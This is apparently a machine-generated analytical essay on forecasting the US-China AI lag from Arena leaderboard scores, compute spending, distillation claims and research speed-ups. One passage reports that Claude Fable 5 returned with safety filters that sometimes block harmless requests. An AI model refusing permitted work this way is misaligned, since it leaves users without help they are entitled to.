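The same 39-point gap can convert to a lag of three months or almost five years, because the conversion divides the gap by the leader's rate of improvement. When the top of the board is flat, as it was until September, the divisor is close to zero and the estimated lag becomes very large. Perversely, the follower appears further behind when the leader improves more slowly.

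Changes in Arena's methods also distort the rate. Google's best model had 1,477 points in June 2025. Around October, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1,451. A rate calculated between those dates would be negative, but LMArena had reweighted its votes in July, which probably explains much of the fall.

A better method is to find when the leader first passed the follower's current score. Arena keeps old models in the calculation, so a single day's leaderboard has scores for models of different ages on the same scale.

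On 22 November, Kimi K3 was the top Chinese model, with 1,488 points, and roughly matched the best American model of a year earlier. That model, Gemini 3 Pro, led the text board when Google released it in November 2025, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. A year later it ranked 24th on Arena's board, two places below Kimi K3, with a score between 1,484 and 1,488, inferred from the scores of the models around it.

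But Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so catching up with Gemini 3 Pro took eight months, not twelve. If Gemini 3 Pro is really a few points weaker, Kimi K3 should instead be compared with Claude Opus 4.6, an American model that Arena listed in early February, five months before Kimi K3.

The best estimate of how long China takes to catch up is therefore five to eight months, since the lag should be measured to the date when the follower catches up. This is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months and CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4, both based on tests. Using dates avoids dividing by a rate, but a score difference of less than 4 points still changes the estimate by three months.

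### What a forecast needs besides the score

An Arena score describes an existing model. To forecast future models, we need evidence about what goes into them, and at least four factors matter.

Luong compares the computing power used in the largest known training runs of 2025. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 33 to 1. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Estimates of spending by China's main cloud providers ranged from under $40 billion to $98 billion.

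A 33-to-1 advantage in computing power has so far produced a modest lead in votes, so more computing power doesn't translate directly into Arena points. DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of the leading American model despite export controls. 祁 argues that China's shortage of computing power will matter more from now on, because labs train agents by having them attempt tasks over and over, which takes a lot of it. China's own chips could ease the shortage, and JPMorganChase notes reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips.

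Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos models aren't on Arena's boards, but JPMorganChase treats Mythos as evidence of a possible sudden shift in the balance of cyber power. It reports that some people in China call Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", a shock in the other direction.

Government decisions can also remove a model the public already has. According to 商傳媒, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after announcing it in June. It came back on 1 July with new safety filters that sometimes block harmless requests, which is probably why Arena restarted Fable 5's vote count on several boards from that date.

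A lab can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 accounts to people connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it described a larger campaign. These are Anthropic's findings, and 祁 notes that the companies have not confirmed all the details.

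Others doubt how much distillation explains. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Beijing calls the accusations baseless. It also quotes Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, who attributes much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

Forecasts depend on how much distillation has contributed to Chinese labs' progress. If it contributed a lot, these labs can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake American ones, and the gap should widen as American companies block distillation. If it contributed little, blocking it will have little effect. Distillation could also raise arena scores more than performance on hard tasks, because a model trained on another's answers picks up their style.

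祁 reports an estimate from METR, an independent evaluation group, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is uncertain, but METR thinks the main cause is probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Suppose the leader kept up that rate for a year while a follower that started seven months behind kept to the old pace. The leader would make 22.8 months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, and the follower would make 12, so the gap would grow from 7 months' worth of progress to almost 18. The follower would be only about nine calendar months behind, because the leader now makes more progress each month. A forecast that tracked only the calendar lag would miss most of the change.

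The example assumes that Chinese labs don't speed up too, which seems unlikely, since they also have strong coding models. A bigger problem for Arena is that Anthropic's best text score rose by only 4 points between March and November, during this supposed acceleration.

### Who will top the board, and who will lead

Arena has advantages as a forecasting signal. Its scores are public and change every week, while the AI Index appears once a year and CAISI evaluates one model at a time. Because the prompts are new, labs can't easily prepare by memorising answers. The same pool of voters has also judged American and Chinese models since 2023, and by early 2025 the scores reflected real progress by Chinese models in catching up. The Intelligence Index is less consistent over time because its tests keep changing.

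However, the text board, which people usually quote, measures how close the two countries are in chat, and Arena's boards for harder work show larger gaps. In late November the American lead on web development was 73 points. On the agent board, IT之家 listed the best Chinese entry, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, in 18th place at 7.3%, compared with 27.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Arena is the best source for forecasting who will top Arena, which is what the markets pay out on. That forecast requires the current scores and their intervals, the likely release dates, the market's rules on ties and style control, and a guess at how many versions each lab is testing. For forecasting which country will have the more capable models, the text board is weak evidence, much less useful than results on private tests and evidence about computing power and research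 speed.

Forecasts based on arena scores and forecasts based on long tasks can disagree in either direction. A Chinese lab that privately tested many versions and tuned one for voters, as Meta did with the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, could take first place in the arena while trailing by months on long tasks.

The reverse is possible too. If a Chinese lab offered the world's strongest model only in China, the public board would not include it. A US ban could also remove Chinese models from the rankings without making them weaker. In July, DW reported that President Trump was threatening to block access to Chinese models in the United States, where Arena is based.
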